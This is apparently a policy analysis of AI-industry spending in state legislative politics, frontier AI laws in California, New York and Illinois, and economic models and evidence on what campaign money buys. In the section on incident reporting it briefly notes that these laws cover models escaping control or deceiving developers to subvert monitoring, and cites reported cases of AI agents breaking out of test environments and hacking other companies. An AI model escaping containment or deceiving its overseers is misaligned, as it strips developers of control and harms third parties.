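# Industry Spending in State Legislatures and the Durability of State AI Regulation

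## State legislatures, political money and frontier AI law

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, which regulate developers of the most capable general AI models to address the severe harms those models could cause. So far, America's binding rules for such models have come from the states. Technology companies have begun to spend heavily on state politics. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, cites a watchdog group's count of more than $20 million in AI money in state races by August 2026, most of it from Meta and Google. How far such money can shape technical law, and whether it makes state rules less durable than federal ones, depends a good deal on how states make laws and which kinds of political spending the courts protect.

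### How a state makes a law

Nearly 7,400 lawmakers serve in the states' 99 legislative chambers, according to *State Legislatures*, a guide from the government-relations firm MultiState. Every state has two chambers except Nebraska, which has one. *Number of Legislators and Length of Terms in Years* (2021), a table from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), lists 120 legislators for California, 60 for Alaska and 236 for Georgia. A California senator represents about a million people, while a member of Alaska's lower house represents fewer than 20,000. A sum that would have little effect on a California senate race could pay to reach every household in an Alaska house district.

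Legislatures also differ in legislative capacity, which political scientists also call professionalism. It consists of the time, pay, staff and expert help that members have for their work. California and New York pay their legislators a full-time salary. New Hampshire pays $200 for a two-year term, and the Texas legislature holds a regular session only every second year, for at most 140 days. Williams reports in *Overview of Legislative Staff and Staffing Structures* that full-time legislatures have larger staffs than part-time ones.

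A member introduces a bill, and a committee then hears it, amends it or lets it die. If the full chamber passes it, the other chamber repeats the process, and both must agree on one text before it goes to the governor. If the governor vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if a supermajority of legislators overrides the veto, as the textbook chapter *State and Local Government* explains. Overrides are rare in most states, so the governor's decision is often final. California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, passed both chambers in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Opponents can defeat a bill by winning at any one stage of this process. Once the bill is law, its supporters have that advantage, because a repeal has to get through the same committees, chambers and governor.

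In New York, the governor may sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on those terms in December 2025 and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 are therefore often wrong about the law that will take effect.

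About half the states, including California but not New York, also let citizens put a proposed law on the ballot. California's legislature generally cannot amend a statute adopted this way unless the measure allows it or voters approve the change, so these laws can be unusually hard to undo.

Many state legislators hold safe seats, which one party is nearly certain to win. The main contest for these seats is the primary, where candidates compete for their party's nomination. Turnout is low, and voters cannot use party labels to choose between the candidates, as most voters do in November. Most state legislative races and primaries are low-information races, in which most voters know little about the candidates.

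### What the law lets money do

A direct contribution is money a donor gives to a candidate's campaign. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed governments to cap these contributions because large ones may buy favors or appear to, but it struck down caps on what people spend on their own political speech. Many states cap contributions, a good number bar corporations from making them, and a few set no limit for any donor.

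An independent expenditure is money spent to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any candidate's campaign. Until 2010, federal law and many states' laws barred corporations from using their own treasuries for independent expenditures. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that such bans violate the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that spending without a candidate's cooperation does not give rise to corruption or its appearance, so the government has no sufficient reason to ban it. The ruling left in place the federal ban on corporate contributions to candidates and the requirement to disclose who paid for an advertisement.

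Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*, a federal appeals court ruled that the government may not limit contributions to groups that make only independent expenditures. The judges reasoned that if independent expenditures cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to these groups. The case concerned individual donors, but the Federal Election Commission soon applied the same reasoning to corporations and unions. The result was the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures. Other federal appeals courts reached the same conclusion about state-level committees, which are also called super PACs. A company that is allowed to give little or nothing to a legislative candidate can therefore give $10 million to a committee that advertises for that candidate. Political scientists use the term "outside spending" for all election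 spending by groups other than the candidates' own campaigns.

Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor may be a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its own. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* lists such nonprofits on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. One, Build American AI, is linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Another, Public First Action, favors stronger AI oversight and has three PACs attached. The AI company Anthropic is a major donor to it.

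Two other forms of spending, lobbying and ballot-measure campaigns, do not involve candidates. Lobbyists are paid to persuade legislators and officials directly. States require them to register and report, but do not cap what their clients spend. Ballot-measure spending funds campaigns for or against proposed laws that voters decide directly. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that states may not bar corporations from this spending, and in 1981 that a city could not cap contributions to ballot-measure committees.

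### Three routes from money to law

Political spending can change who sits in the legislature. Meta and Google created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for California legislative candidates, and according to Jenkins, Meta-funded super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates in the 2026 cycle. This spending can alter a statute only if the advertising changes who wins and the winners vote differently than their opponents would have, and neither is guaranteed.

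Money can also influence sitting members through lobbying, contributions and the fear of a hostile campaign. In 2026 Leading the Future ran an $8 million campaign against Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who had sponsored the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for a safe seat in Congress. Three AI-focused PACs spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores, who finished a close second. Other legislators could conclude that sponsoring an AI bill attracts well-funded opposition or well-funded support. Either conclusion would affect which bills they introduce, an effect that can't be measured by tallying spending per race.

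A third way to influence legislation is to supply the information and text that legislators use. Few members can draft a definition of a frontier model unaided, so an outside group may offer testimony or a complete model bill, which is a draft law for legislators to introduce, often in many states at once. Supporters of regulation do this as well as industry. California Legislature (2025), an official analysis of the state's SB 53, lists the bill's source as three advocacy groups that wanted the regulation: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The staff time for this work costs far less than television advertising, and the work directly shapes the wording of the law.

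### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The two laws share most of their definitions word for word, according to the enacted California text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amended text from the New York State Legislature. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have the heavier duties and face the penalties that the attorney general can seek.

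Both laws focus on catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

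A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Neither California nor New York sets the danger threshold or prescribes safeguards. The company chooses its own commitments, and the state can fine it for breaking them. The company may also loosen them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. But this approach exposes a cautious company to more legal risk than one that makes vague commitments. New York discourages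 vagueness slightly by requiring frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches it.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. Both laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and both let companies redact trade secrets.

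The duty to report a critical safety incident is narrower than its name suggests. Theft of a model's weights (its numerical parameters) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several recent cases of AI agents that broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. On a plain reading of the definitions, such a breakout with no injuries and less than $1 billion in damage would be reportable only if it also involved this kind of deception.

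The two laws differ mainly in how closely the state can supervise:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts enough reasonably to believe, that an incident occurred |
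| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement, including major owners, at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs |
| Power to write rules | Limited to accepting equivalent federal reporting standards | General, including possible further reporting duties |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers | No provisions |
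| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

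### Four tests of durability

A rule is durable if, despite opposition, it becomes law, keeps its substance, stays in force, and is enforced by the state. It is fragile if it fails easily at any of these four tests. Changes that help a bill pass one test can hurt it on another. SB 1047 never became law. SB 53 did, but only after its authors dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, among other concessions to opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Counting enacted bills would therefore score SB 53 as a plain success for regulation, even though comparing texts would show a partial success for industry.

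A state AI law's survival depends on courts, later legislatures and, above all, pre-emption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules on a subject. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. An executive order cannot do this on its own authority, so President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI rules set up a task force to challenge them in court. Drafts in both houses of Congress in 2026 would have overridden those rules by statute. States also pre-empt local rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it voids local ordinances adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

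Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's oversight office in September 2026, little more than three months before the law takes effect. The office opened registration on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit that was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The fines are modest for companies of this size. California's maximum is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and ten such fines would equal the budget of California Leads. Fear of penalties under the present law therefore does little to explain political spending on this scale. The companies are more likely concerned about stricter laws that a state could pass next.

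## What theory predicts about the price of influence in small and large legislatures

Whether $10 million is a lot to spend on preventing a stricter law depends on what influence over a legislature costs. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of that price, mostly with national parliaments or Congress in mind. Several of these models imply that influence costs less in the states, but some of their assumptions don't fit state politics or the AI industry.

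### Factions in small polities

James Madison made the best-known case that small societies are easier to dominate. In *Federalist 10* (1787), an essay in favor of ratifying the US Constitution, he traced most factions to the "various and unequal distribution of property." He argued that a small society contains few distinct interests, so one of them is more likely to form a majority, and its members can more easily agree on a plan and carry it out. In his view, a large republic contains so many interests that no single one is likely to prevail.

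Madison worried mainly about majorities, since voters can defeat a minority faction at the polls. AI developers are a tiny minority in every state, so Madison's argument alone gives no reason to expect them to do better in Sacramento than in Washington. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 how a minority can win. People who share an interest often fail to act on it because each would rather let the others contribute. A few companies with a great deal at stake overcome this problem more easily than millions of people with a little at stake each. The federal sugar program is a standard example. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) cites a government estimate that the program moved $1.1 billion a year from consumers to sugar producers and processors between 1989 and 1991. That was less than $5 a year per American, too little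 to make writing to Congress worthwhile for most people, but the producers had a great deal at stake.

The costs of a frontier AI law also fall on a few companies, while the benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, goes to everyone, including people in other states. Olson's reasoning therefore predicts a strong lobby against such laws and hardly any lobby for them. Anthropic's support for stronger oversight and the spending for Alex Bores show that the second half of that prediction was wrong.

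### What a party charges for a concession

Olson's argument explains who organizes, but not why a politician would take an organized group's money in exchange for supporting an unpopular policy. *Electoral Competition with Informed and Uninformed Voters* (Baron 1994) addresses this with a model of two kinds of voters. Informed voters know the candidates' policies and vote on them, while campaign spending can sway uninformed voters, who don't know the policies. A candidate who favors an interest group loses informed votes but gains money to win uninformed ones. If the share of uninformed voters is high enough, the two candidates adopt different policies, and the gap between those policies widens as the share grows.

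This result holds for what Baron calls particularistic policies, such as a tax break for one firm. For collective policies, on which several groups may compete, Baron assumes that groups take the candidates' positions as given and donate only to help a favorite win. Both candidates settle on the position of the median informed voter, so no group has a favorite and contributions fall to zero. A frontier AI law looks more like a collective policy because it covers every large developer and has organized supporters, so the model implies that money should hardly matter. That prediction depends on the assumption that groups do not donate to change candidates' positions.

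Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, dropped that restriction and let groups offer money on condition that a party changes its position. Their model has two parties competing for seats in a parliament. The parties' ideological positions are fixed, but they will bargain over other policies, and each wants as many seats as possible. Suppose a lobby asks a party to give up the policy that informed voters like best. The smallest payment that leaves the party no worse off is

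(1 − α)f ÷ αh × L

Here α is the uninformed share of voters, and L is the average loss to informed voters from the concession. f measures how readily informed voters switch parties over such a loss, and h measures how much of the uninformed vote a dollar moves. The numerator, multiplied by L, gives the votes the party loses among informed voters. The denominator gives the votes the party wins back among uninformed voters with each dollar.

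The price falls quickly as α, the share of uninformed voters, rises. The ratio (1 − α)/α is 1 when half the voters are uninformed, a quarter at 80 percent, and a ninth at 90 percent. If most voters in a congressional race knew the candidates' positions on AI and few in a state legislative race did, the same concession would cost far less at the state level. But few voters may know those positions in either race, in which case the difference in price would be small.

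District size affects h, because a dollar reaches a larger share of the voters in a small district. But a group that wants to change a statute needs many seats, and dividing a state into more districts makes each seat cheaper while increasing the number the group must win. Reaching every voter in half of a state's districts therefore costs about the same whether there are 40 districts or 400. On this reasoning, influence costs less in a state with fewer people, but a legislature with fewer members is no cheaper to influence.

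Fewer and larger districts may instead make each member's campaign more expensive and members more dependent on donors. Strickland (2022), in *Legislature Size and Interest Mobilization*, tested a version of this idea in three states that had cut their number of seats, comparing each with a composite of other states. The number of organizations with registered lobbyists did not change in Massachusetts or Rhode Island. It rose by 25 percent in Illinois, but Illinois had changed its voting system at the same time, and the groups that rely most on money were not especially likely to be among the newcomers. Strickland counted organizations but did not measure how often they got their way, so the results do not show how a legislature's size affects the price of a concession.

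The formula gives the least that a party will accept. How much a lobby will pay depends on whether the party can enact the policy it wants, and in Grossman and Helpman's model the party that expects more seats gives more weight to the lobby's interests. This suggests that a state under one party's firm control is a good place for an industry to spend money. The model fits primaries in safe seats less well. Without party labels to guide them, uninformed voters may respond more to advertising, which lowers the price of influence. But the candidates also resemble each other on most issues, so informed voters can switch candidates over AI policy without giving up much on other issues, which raises the price.

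The result changes again when opposing lobbies bid, because the model gives the members of every organized group equal weight. If every voter belonged to exactly one such group and the informed voters were a representative sample, the parties would choose the policies that serve voters best, regardless of how many voters were uninformed. *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections* (Cox 2024) estimates a model of congressional elections and finds that political competition weakens the effects of super PACs, although on average they have helped Republicans. Both sides can usually find large donors in congressional races, but a state legislative race may attract money from only one side, leaving nothing to offset it.

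### When local government is easier to capture

Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000), in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, used the same kind of model to compare levels of government directly. By capture they mean that policy serves an organized interest at other voters' expense. Their voters are poor, middle-income or rich, and the rich are at least as well informed as the others. The only lobby represents the rich, some of whom contribute while the rest free-ride. Each party maximizes the welfare of informed voters, with extra weight on the rich. This extra weight equals the share of the rich who contribute, multiplied by the effectiveness of campaign money and the party's chance of winning. If a party's chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 percent and nothing else changes, the extra weight rises by 80 percent.

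The model starts from a case in which local and national capture are equal. All districts are alike and their votes swing together, the majority party governs alone, voters are equally informed at both levels, and the rich are equally well organized at both. Changing one assumption at a time shows what could make capture differ between the two levels. Local capture is greater if voters know more about national politics. It is also greater if the rich find it harder to organize nationally, which is close to Madison's point.

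Other changes have the opposite effect. If districts are alike beforehand but each has its own unpredictable swings, local results are less certain than the national one, so a lobby has less reason to invest in the locally dominant party and local capture is lower. But if some districts lean heavily toward one party and others toward its rival, local contests are lopsided while the national contest is close, and local capture is higher. Bardhan and Mookherjee also find that a national party can move campaign money to where it sways the most voters, which makes contributions more valuable to the party and lets the lobby buy concessions for less. Sharing power between parties at the national level, however, limits capture there. Bardhan and Mookherjee conclude that the overall comparison "may well turn out to be context- and system-specific."

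For AI laws, the assumption about voters' knowledge probably implies more capture in the states, because voters know little about the candidates in many state races. Lopsided competition probably does too, since Democrats dominate California's legislature while control of Congress is usually in doubt. The point about organization matters less, because the same few companies lobby at both levels and don't need to build a separate coalition in each state. The ability to move money around is also no longer unique to national campaigns, since a national super PAC or company can shift its spending between states as easily as a party shifts it between districts.

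### The puzzle of the missing money

If concessions are this cheap, companies should be buying many more of them. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed this out in 1972, when US campaign spending was about $200 million and the policies at stake were worth hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere and his co-authors show a similar gap in 2000, when defense contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while procurement contracts totaled about $134 billion. Legal limits don't explain the gap, since only 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the $10,000 limit and 40 percent of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

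Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that contributions buy very little. They surveyed nearly 40 articles on PAC money and votes in Congress and found that, in three out of four instances, contributions had no statistically significant effect or one in the wrong direction. They also analyzed the US Chamber of Commerce's scores of House members' votes between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, while a change in the party holding the seat was associated with a change of more than 30. When they compared each legislator only with their own record in other years, the effect of money disappeared. They believe most donors give for the satisfaction of taking part, much as they give to charity.

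This is serious evidence against the idea that industries buy votes with contributions, but it only partly applies to the states. One of their explanations is that members of Congress can raise enough from individuals to do without interest groups, an alternative that a state legislative candidate may not have. Their data also come from a period when outside spending was small, and roll-call votes don't show what happened to a bill before the vote. A legislator who votes for a bill after helping to remove its audit requirement appears in the data as a supporter of regulation.

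Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, propose a different solution, in which most of the influence comes from contributions that groups threaten to make but never do. In their model, a group's offer to one candidate can also depend on what her opponent does. Suppose a group offers the stronger candidate $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off relative to her opponent, so the offer influences her as much as a $12,000 gift would. If the race is close enough, the group can obtain support from both candidates without paying either.

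An interest group can use the same reserve to threaten many legislators at once, as long as few of them defy the threat. In the 1998 election cycle, 17 sugar-related PACs gave $1.2 million to House candidates and kept $800,000 in reserve. Chamon and Kaplan calculate that the threats would have totaled $348 million if every House winner had feared the whole reserve. The legal cap on contributions reduced the plausible figure to $48 million, still 40 times what these PACs gave in House races. Independent expenditures have no such cap, so Chamon and Kaplan expect *Citizens United* to have increased interest groups' influence. The largest groups may even spend less, since threats alone can get them what they want.

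The threat is weaker against legislators who act together. A committee with $10 million can spend $1 million against each of ten members who defy it, but only about $167,000 against each of sixty. A lone sponsor of an AI bill is therefore more exposed than each member of the majority that passes it. The model has only one interest group, so it leaves out rivals who promise to defend the target, as Bores's supporters did. It also leaves out primaries, where a threat against a legislator in a safe seat would have to succeed.

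Chamon and Kaplan studied PACs that gave to both parties in House elections from 1984 to 1990. Even in races where the winner took no more than 51 percent of the vote, only 7.4 percent of these PACs' money went to matching gifts on both sides, whereas earlier models predicted an even split between opponents in very close races. The PACs gave about $182,000 on average to candidates who won easily, compared with $133,000 to candidates in close races. The threat model predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if companies simply wanted good relations with likely winners. The direct evidence for threats is anecdotal.

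### Having to win in every large state

All of these models assume that a legislature's decision affects only its own voters, but state AI laws may also affect people in other states. A developer trains one frontier model and offers it across the country. If a large state requires the developer to publish a safety framework or pass an audit, the developer could withdraw from that state, but it would lose many customers. If it complies, people everywhere can read the framework, and it would be hard to limit the audit to safety work that concerns one state. So the strictest large state may in effect set the national rule. Under Illinois's law, for example, large developers will need an auditor even though California dropped audits from SB 53.

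The argument works for duties that concern how a company develops and tests a model, but less well for rules about a feature that the company can switch off for users in one state. A small state has less power over a developer, because the developer loses little by leaving. The argument also depends on courts letting the state apply its law to a company based elsewhere.

Where these conditions hold, an industry that wants to avoid a rule altogether has to block it in every large state. Suppose there are five such states, and the industry wins in each with probability 0.7. If the outcomes are independent, it wins in all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. For an even chance of winning all five, it would need to win in each state with probability 0.87. Supporters can also reintroduce a defeated bill. If the industry had to win all five contests again the following year at the same odds,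 its chance of winning all ten would be under 3 percent.

Independence is the weak assumption here. The same companies fund the campaigns in different states, legislators copy each other's bills, and an AI accident or a recession would affect all five debates. To see how much this matters, suppose that with probability c a single national event decides all five contests together, and that otherwise they remain independent. The correlation between any two states' outcomes is then also c, and the industry's chance of blocking the rule everywhere is 0.7c + 0.17(1 − c):

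| Correlation between states | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of blocking the rule in all five | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

At a correlation of 1, the five states amount to a single contest, like the one supporters of regulation face in Congress. An industry with a 0.7 chance of blocking a federal bill has the same chance of facing no federal rule. By this measure, state regulation is much harder to prevent, even if each legislature is no harder to influence than Congress.

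Congress could also undo all of the industry's defeats in the states by pre-empting their laws. This would require the industry to pass a bill, which is usually much harder than stopping one. But if the state contests are independent, even a 0.2 chance that Congress pre-empts whatever rules the states adopt would raise the industry's overall chance of escaping them from 0.17 to 0.33. To gain as much in the states alone, the industry would have to raise its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8 in all five. This helps explain why companies that lobby state legislatures also work for federal pre-emption.

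The national reach of a state law has another consequence, which favors the industry. A company that expects California's rule to govern its operations everywhere has a national stake in a California senate race and may spend accordingly. Concessions that are cheap because voters know little then attract companies with far more to lose than any in-state business. Heavy spending in the right five states could therefore raise the 0.7. Companies may also settle for softening a bill, although a softer law in four states does them little good if the fifth adopts the strict version.

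### What evidence could test these predictions

Studies of campaign advertising can measure h, the number of votes a dollar moves, and show whether it is larger in low-information races. If h is small even there, the informed-voter models lose most of their explanatory power in the states. Chamon and Kaplan's claim that lifting spending limits increases industry influence can be tested in the states that had to allow corporate election spending after 2010. The test has to examine policy as well as spending, because when a threat to spend works, the industry doesn't have to spend. If the effects of threats are visible at all, they should appear in which legislators stop sponsoring bills and what sponsors remove from them. Bill histories record some of these changes, but not the bills that legislators never introduced.

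The many-states argument is easier to check. It predicts that industries will win most of their state fights, still end up under rules they opposed, and then turn to Congress. Earlier industry campaigns can show how often this happened and how strongly outcomes were correlated across states. The calculation depends most on that correlation.

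## What campaign advertising buys in races voters know little about

Two quantities in Grossman and Helpman's formula bear directly on campaign advertising: the share of voters who don't know the candidates' policies, and how much of those voters' support a dollar can move. Surveys give a fair idea of the share of uninformed voters in state legislative races. The effect of a dollar is harder to measure because campaigns spend where they expect to do well, so a winner's heavy spending may not have caused the win. Field experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which voters receive a real campaign's messages, but few have covered state legislative races.

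### How little voters know about their legislators

More than 80 percent of voters do not know who their state legislator is, and 40 percent do not know which party controls the legislature, according to *Book excerpt* (Rogers, 2023), from *Accountability in State Legislatures*. When Rogers polled Tennessee voters in 2012, 11 percent could name their state representative and 22 percent could pick the right name from a list of five, as Route Fifty's *Are elections enough to keep state legislators in check?* (2023) reports. Random guessing would have produced about 20 percent on the list question. In the Niskanen Center's *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public*, Rogers says that about 13 percent of people name their member of the US House instead of their state legislator.

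If these figures are a fair guide, the uninformed share of voters in a state legislative race is at least 0.8. The share in a US House race is probably lower. In national surveys between 2006 and 2018, 47 percent of respondents could not place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 15 percent for presidential candidates. But placing a candidate on a scale is a different task from naming a sitting member. A voter who can do both may still not know what the candidate thinks about audits of AI developers, and the uninformed share on that subject is probably close to 1 in both kinds of race.

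Newspapers once did more to inform these voters. The number of reporters covering state government has fallen by a third since the turn of the century, and Rogers estimates that coverage would have to triple before voters knew as much about their legislature as they do about Congress. Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, measured the effects of this coverage. A newspaper writes more about a legislator when many of its readers live in that legislator's district, and how closely newspaper markets match district lines is more or less accidental. In 2020, for example, Madison's main newspaper had a much larger share of its readers in its local state senate district than Milwaukee's did, because the Milwaukee paper sells across Wisconsin.

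Myers compared districts on this measure from 2000 to 2022 and found that where the match was closer, voters knew more about their legislator and were less likely to skip the legislative race on their ballot. Being moderate also helped candidates more in these districts, and incumbents had a larger advantage. A district that loses its newspaper therefore loses a source of information that advertisers don't control. Its incumbent may also have less of a reputation to set against attack ads, though this is an inference, since Myers did not study advertising.

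Voters who know so little rarely punish a legislator for a particular vote. Rogers found no sign that they do, even on controversial subjects such as immigration and collective bargaining. A legislator who weakens an AI bill to avoid a hostile campaign probably loses very little support.

### Why the party label matters

Voters who have never heard of either candidate can still see which one is the Democrat. In general elections, that is enough for most people to choose, and their view of the national parties largely decides state races. Over the past century, the national swing in state legislative seats has had a 0.96 correlation with the swing in US House seats. Rogers also finds that opinions of the president predict votes for state legislators better than opinions of the legislature do.

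Advertising and other campaign contact change few votes in general elections, but more in primaries and ballot measures. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2017) combined the results of 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, door-to-door canvassing, television and online ads. When campaigns contacted voters in the last two months before a general election, a candidate's support rose by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. The average effect was 3.2 points for ballot measures (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 5.0) and 4.5 points for primaries.

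Few of the existing experiments had measured face-to-face persuasion precisely, so Kalla and Broockman ran nine more studies with Working America, a canvassing organization. Voters first took what looked like an ordinary opinion survey. Canvassers later visited them and delivered either a case for a candidate or an unrelated message, and a follow-up survey measured the difference between the two groups. Combining the studies from the last two months of the 2016 campaign with earlier experiments on personal contact gave an average effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Since canvassers had spoken to these voters, the small effect can't be the result of people throwing away a leaflet or leaving the room during a commercial.

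Kalla and Broockman's explanation is partly that, by the autumn, voters have already heard most of what they care to remember about the candidates. Also, because people's views on issues now closely match their party's, learning a candidate's position usually gives them another reason to vote as they already intended. In a primary or on a ballot measure, voters can't choose by party label, so a new fact or a familiar name can still decide their vote.

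One of Kalla and Broockman's experiments comes close to testing the effect of party labels directly. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left leaflets about both the governor's race, which had party labels on the ballot, and a state supreme court race, which did not. The leaflets raised support for the favored judicial candidate by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 9 percentage points by their rule of thumb. The effect in the governor's race was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. This difference fits the explanation, but the estimates are imprecise enough that it could be due to chance.

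The 4.5-point average for primaries is also much less reliable than it looks. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clear, but the average's interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, which includes zero. The average comes from seven estimates, and the largest, 42 points, is for candidates knocking on doors themselves, which a super PAC cannot arrange. The two most precise estimates are 1.4 points for mail and 0.4 for automated phone calls. None of the seven is for television or online advertising. For the impersonal messages an outside committee can buy in bulk, 1 or 2 points is a more reasonable guess than 4.5.

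In California, legislative candidates of all parties run in a single primary with their party preferences on the ballot, and the top two advance to November. In a safe Democratic seat, both may be Democrats. Party labels then don't help voters choose between them, so advertising in the general election may work more as it does in an ordinary primary.

### What television does further down the ballot

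Experiments with television ads are rare because stations sell airtime for a whole media market, a group of counties that receive the same local channels. The best evidence comes from comparing counties. Political scientists matched county results in more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018 to the number of ads each side aired in the last two months of the campaign. They first followed every county with advertising data over time, adjusting for its usual partisan leaning and for anything that affected the whole state in a given year. In a stricter analysis, they compared neighboring counties in the same state but in different media markets. These neighbors tend to have similar voters but see different numbers of ads, because campaigns buy time with each market's big cities in mind rather than the counties at its edge.

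Raw spending figures can be very misleading. Without any of these adjustments, an advantage of 100 airings in a presidential race appears to add 0.158 points to a candidate's share of the vote. In the border comparison, it adds 0.018 points, about a ninth as much.

| Office | Gain from 100 more airings than the opponent, all counties (points) | Same, border counties (points) |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.027 | 0.018 |
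| US Senate | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Governor | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| US House | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| State attorney general | 0.260 | 0.192 |
| State treasurer | 0.337 | 0.352 |

Each airing of a campaign ad has roughly two to five times as much effect in races for Congress and governor as in presidential races, and 10 to 19 times as much in races for attorney general and treasurer. But candidates for attorney general and treasurer buy far less advertising, so the total effect varies less across offices than the effect per airing. Going from an extreme disadvantage in airtime to an extreme advantage moves the vote by about 0.5 percentage points for president, 0.9 for the US House and 1.6 for attorney general, which is enough to change the outcome only in close races.

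The sample did not include state legislative races. The pattern suggests that each airing of an ad would have a large effect in them too, since voters know even less about these candidates than about most others on the ballot. But all of the races in the data were general elections between Democrats and Republicans, so the estimates can't be applied to primaries. Broadcast television is also a poor fit for most legislative districts. The Los Angeles media market contains more than a dozen state senate districts, so a committee that advertises there for one candidate pays mostly to reach people who can't vote in that race. This is one reason legislative campaigns rely on mail and online ads.

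Whether the pattern extends to legislative races also depends on why ads work. If ads persuade people, they should work best where voters start with few opinions. If they mainly bring one party's supporters to the polls, they should help that party's whole ticket about equally. The evidence from these races favors persuasion. Additional ads reduced the number of survey respondents with no opinion of a candidate much more in Senate and House races than in presidential ones. An advantage of 100 airings improved a House candidate's rating relative to the opponent's by about half a point on a 100-point scale, but made no measurable difference for presidential candidates. In the border comparison, ads had no detectable effect on the balance of Democratic and Republican turnout, and ads for one office did not help candidates for another.

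Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, made a similar comparison of presidential races between 2004 and 2012 and found an effect of about the same size. When the average citizen saw 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates changed by about half a point. But they attribute much of this effect to turnout. They examined the voting histories of registered partisans living close to each other on opposite sides of a media-market border, and found that advertising changed which party's supporters voted. That may well be true of presidential races, where few voters remain to be persuaded, but it doesn't explain why an airing matters so much more in a race for treasurer.

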